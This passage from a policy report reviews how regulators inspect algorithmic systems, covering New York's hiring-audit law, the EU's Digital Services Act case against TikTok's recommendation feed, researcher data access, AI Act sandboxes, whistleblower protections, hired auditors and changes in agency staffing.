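His other argument for disclosure, that outsiders would use published information even if the agency did not, held up better. University researchers and the ACLU found most of the known defects, and the department used their lists. But the outsiders had to spend hundreds of hours searching for audits because the city keeps no central register of them.

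The evidence on Engler's 2021 warning about paid auditors is mixed. Over half of the published audits contain a ratio below the warning line, which suggests that auditors did not simply flatter their clients. The client's control over publication may be a larger problem, if the audit firms are right about the reports that never appeared. Engler's definition of an audit would have given that control to the auditor. The city's rules exclude auditors who helped to build the tool or have a financial stake in the employer or vendor, but they allow ordinary fees, and the minimum calculations require no access to the code. The market also remained small. After 16 months, Gerchick and colleagues could identify only 11 audit firms and 31 organisations that had posted audits.

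Much of this may be due to one badly drafted law. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that reduces an applicant's data to a score or rank, however the employer claims to use it, and the ACLU study recommends a public register. A law with both features might produce much better information. It is unclear whether New York's law reduced discrimination, because the city has no comparable figures from before 2023, and employers do not have to publish impact ratios for human recruiters, who might treat applicants worse than these systems do.

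It also remains unclear how the law would work under a stronger agency. In January 2026 Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes his first cases, including a lawsuit against a food delivery company and a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency. None was brought under Local Law 144. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November the department had more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools and decide who will respond "before DCWP calls".

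## Investigations, sandboxes, whistleblowers and regulators' staff, 2024 to 2026

New York City left most of the checking to auditors employers paid and to applicants who complained. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has done more of the checking itself. Under the Digital Services Act, it supervises online platforms with over 45 million users in the EU and can demand their internal documents and data. It used these powers on TikTok in 2026.

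### How the Commission examined TikTok

TikTok's "For You" feed chooses videos partly by how a user responded to earlier ones, so a person who watches sad videos gets more of them. The European Commission calls this a "rabbit hole" in its November 2026 notice, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, and warns that it can harm the mental health of minors and vulnerable adults in particular.

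The Act requires a platform to assess the risks its recommendation software creates and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The platform therefore assesses itself first. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined the assessment TikTok published for 2025. TikTok accepted that a long run of similar videos can harm people even if each video complies with its rules. It rated the risk "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them.

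That rating covered a whole category of risks, including dangerous challenges and social comparison. To support it, TikTok cited the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules. But its main safeguard against rabbit holes, called dispersion, is meant to break up series of similar videos that are within the rules, so, as Isola points out, removal figures cannot show whether it works. TikTok also did not disclose how much repetition it tolerates.

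The Commission had better evidence. In February 2026 it had already criticised features such as infinite scroll. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) says it based that finding on TikTok's risk assessments, its internal data and documents, its answers to several requests for information, published research, and interviews with experts on subjects such as behavioural addiction. For the November finding, officials also analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design, according to Martin's *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (2026). They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules because the case was about repetition.

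They concluded that dispersion was ineffective. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while.

The officials told reporters that they had not needed the exact algorithm. In the Trivago case the experts worked from source code, because the court had to decide how much a seller's fee influenced the ranking. The Commission was asking what users see after they watch certain videos, and whether TikTok's safeguards change it. It can answer those questions with test results and company records. The Commission also wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly ask for instead of signals such as viewing time. The same evidence supports that remedy less well, because tests of the present feed cannot show how repetitive the new one would be.

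The findings are preliminary. TikTok can inspect the evidence and reply, and it has called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its annual global revenue. Officials will not reveal their testing methods, because platforms could learn to game them. This is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot check the results for now.

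In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms to recommend content to children based solely on engagement. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. Engler had hoped that agencies would use their findings this way.

The Commission can also make companies preserve evidence before it opens a formal investigation. It ordered the platform X to keep all its internal documents and data on the chatbot Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *EU orders X to preserve all Grok-related documents through 2026*. It opened a formal investigation of Grok later, on 26 January 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

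### What outside researchers have contributed

The Digital Services Act gives outside researchers two ways to get data. They can ask a platform directly for public information, such as posts. For internal data, a national regulator must first vet them. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, makes the final decision for the many platforms with their EU base in Ireland. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains the conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. They must also show that they need the data to study risks to the EU, ask for no more than they need, and publish their results free of charge.

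The vetting system opened in October 2025. One team, including two people who had taken part in a pilot on this kind of access, applied for TikTok data on the first day. The Irish regulator turned them down in February 2026. In the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), the researchers report that they failed on five of seven counts, including proof of their commercial independence and security arrangements.

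According to the European Commission, regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that a Commission official said nobody had yet obtained data but the process was improving. Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said in a talk that regulators had still approved no applications by mid-September, according to the summary in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). She added that applicants have to imagine what internal data a platform might hold, because the catalogues that platforms must publish are superficial.

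Public data can be hard to get too. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes opaque vetting, unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months. X was an extreme case. It approved no applications before 26 January 2024 and had rejected 95.8% of applications by that May, according to Fabbri's *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (2026).

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because these refusals obstructed researchers. The fine also covered misleading users with paid blue checkmarks and keeping a poor public archive of advertisements. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) identifies this as the first non-compliance decision under the Act.

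Outside research helped to prove the last point. A French institute found that the archive contained only 58% of the advertisements that a sample of users saw in 2023 and 2024, and the Commission's own research supported this result. Officials also tested the archive and found that each search took at least 3 minutes and 20 seconds, because the page made exactly 100 checks of two seconds each before it released a report, even an empty one.

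So independent research has informed enforcement, but without the new access to internal data, which did not exist when the French institute did its study. Missing advertisements are also easier to detect from outside than the effects of a recommendation system. Fabbri notes that most of the evidence against X was of a kind researchers could reproduce without confidential information. Researchers know this only because a committee of the US House of Representatives released the Commission's unpublished decision in January 2026.

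### Sandboxes under the EU AI Act

Developers enter a sandbox voluntarily, so a regulator who wants to learn from one has to give them a reason to join. As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act required every member state to have an AI sandbox by 2 August 2026. The developer and the authority agree on a plan, then test the system for a limited time before it goes on sale. Small companies and start-ups have priority. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, expects the main participants to be developers of high-risk systems, such as software for filtering job applicants.

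Ahern doubts that many developers will find the sandbox attractive. Unlike some financial sandboxes, it cannot relax the law for them, and completing it does not create a presumption that their system complies. They also have to show a regulator confidential material. They could instead follow the official technical standards and go straight to the assessment that the Act requires before sale.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, gave member states another year, until August 2027, to open their sandboxes. It also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The delays help authorities that had not finished preparing, but they also give developers less reason to seek advice soon, because the high-risk duties do not yet apply.

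Spain started early, with a pilot sandbox that worked with 12 high-risk systems. In December 2025 the government published 16 guides from the project on how to comply with the Act. Companies that never entered the sandbox can use these guides, just as they can use the British exit reports that Engler valued.

It is less certain that regulators learn much from sandboxes. *Learning from Practice* (2025), from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank, draws on interviews and a roundtable with people who had run or joined sandboxes. It describes regulators gaining practical experience of new technology, but warns that exit reports may achieve little if nobody builds the lessons into wider regulatory practice. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office has since added a cheaper service that answers developers' questions within 15 working days. An agency with few technical staff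 might do better to start with a service like this.

Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *The Bathtub of European AI Governance*, describe how lessons from sandboxes could lead to changes in the rules under the AI Act. A developer's tests produce evidence about one system. National authorities and EU advisory bodies collect such evidence from many developers, and the Commission can then change the detailed rules or propose amendments to the law. They argue that the Act provides no clear technical basis for passing this information on at scale. They want sandboxes to use consistent, reproducible tests, because otherwise the Commission could receive dozens of results about bias or accuracy that it cannot compare.

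Their model is theoretical, and they did not measure what any regulator had learned. Such measurements are scarce. Ahern cites studies that link financial sandboxes to more investment in start-ups, and mixed findings on whether they increase competition, but a regulator can't judge from either outcome whether a sandbox uncovers harm.

### Whistleblowers and hired auditors

*Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy* (Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues, 2024), a Georgetown Law paper, found that American whistleblower protections fit the technology industry poorly. Technology workers relied mainly on a labour law and a financial reform law, which both cover fairly narrow kinds of wrongdoing. The paper proposes protecting employees who report that a company has no adequate system for keeping its promises, even if they cannot prove that it broke one. For example, an engineer often knows that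 nobody tests a model for bias long before anyone can show that the model is biased.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, fills part of the gap. Developers of the most powerful AI models may not punish safety staff who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Staff can report to the state's Attorney General, to federal authorities or inside the company, and the largest developers must offer an anonymous internal channel. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It would not protect an employee of a small vendor who reported that the company's software rejects older job applicants. The Attorney General does not have to publish annual summaries of the reports until 2027, so there is no official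 count of people who have used the protection.

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The deadline implements a voluntary accord that companies signed with President Trump in September.

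If the companies hire the auditors, they presumably also choose and pay them, which is the arrangement Engler warned about in 2021. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor who starts work in December will have no common standard to check those controls against. These six companies are under far more public scrutiny than a vendor of hiring software, which may make a careless audit riskier for everyone involved, but only if the public can see the audit.

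Cohen and colleagues describe how honest auditors can go wrong. They may check that a company has a policy instead of checking what its staff do, and if they work closely with the company for long enough, they may come to see themselves as part of its compliance team. Cohen and colleagues still say that abolishing audits would be disastrous, because no government could inspect every company itself. They propose a public board to oversee the auditors.

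Under Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can appoint a "skilled person" to report on a platform, or require the platform to appoint one whom Ofcom has approved. In both cases the platform pays, but Ofcom controls the choice of expert. The accord's six companies could voluntarily adopt a similar arrangement by letting a government body select their auditors.

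### What an agency needs to inspect a system

In a black-box test, an agency sends inputs to a system and studies the outputs without looking inside. It might, for example, place two job advertisements on a social network and compare who sees them. Cohen and colleagues think such tests can reveal much discrimination if companies do not interfere. Uber once used its data to identify city transport officials and reject their ride requests. A company that recognises a regulator's test accounts could show them an unusually well-behaved version of its product. The paper therefore recommends banning companies from evading tests and requiring them to make systems easier to test, for instance through a private connection that lets the agency's software collect public posts.

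Testing from outside can show that a system discriminates, but often not why. To find out why, an agency may need the training data, the model's internal settings, and records of the versions that developers tried and rejected. It may also need the company's A/B tests, which compare the results of giving different groups of users different versions of a product.

TikTok's history shows why these records matter. Martin describes an internal review, obtained by Bloomberg, which showed that the company had kept a control group of about 10% of its users who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One user in that group was a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022. A regulator with a handful of test accounts might have found that some feeds were more repetitive than others, but could easily have missed the reason.

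Companies sometimes say they have never studied the question a regulator is asking, so Cohen and colleagues want agencies to be able to order the study. An agency that suspects a screen design of manipulating customers could make the company test it against a different design in an A/B test. For systems where mistakes could be disastrous, such as voting machines or power grids, an agency could require copies of all the code, data and software needed to reproduce a result exactly. This can be very expensive for large systems, so Cohen and colleagues would reserve it for high-stakes cases or for companies that have already cheated.

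To make sense of thousands of internal messages, an agency first has to know which team can overrule another and what managers reward. Data scientists are not necessarily good at this, so the paper recommends training people in qualitative research too. It also proposes a central federal board to advise other agencies, so that each one would not have to recruit every kind of specialist.

### Agencies that gained and lost capacity

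Of the authorities Engler named, the Commission can show the clearest gain. Officials told reporters they had spent two and a half years building the tools and methods behind the TikTok case. A new team should probably not expect similar findings in its first year.

Ofcom also hired several hundred people to enforce the Online Safety Act, which lets it require a platform to demonstrate its algorithms remotely and in real time. Its first fines under the Act, in 2025, were for missing age checks and unanswered requests for information. Those breaches are much easier to prove than a fault in a recommendation system, and an agency's other powers are of little use if companies can ignore its requests.

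The US Federal Trade Commission has been shrinking, and its chairman told Congress in May 2025 that he planned to cut its staff from about 1,300 to about 1,100. But the agency can order companies to answer detailed questions even when it does not suspect a violation. That September it sent such orders to seven companies that offer companion chatbots, asking, among other things, how they test for harm to children. Written questions suit an agency with fewer staff because the companies do most of the work. Checking the answers would require data scientists, whom Engler wanted agencies to hire.

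The CFPB lost the most. Cohen and colleagues had presented it in 2024 as a model for other agencies, because its examiners could visit lenders, interview staff, test transactions and demand records without first opening an investigation. In April 2025 its new leadership tried to dismiss about 1,500 of roughly 1,700 employees, but a court blocked the dismissals. In July Congress cut by almost half the maximum the bureau can draw from the Federal Reserve, which funds it.

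In May 2025 the bureau also withdrew 67 guidance documents, including the 2022 policy Engler had cited on explaining credit refusals that involve algorithms. The law behind it did not change, so rejected borrowers are still entitled to an explanation, but a lender that gives a vague one has less reason to expect scrutiny from the CFPB.
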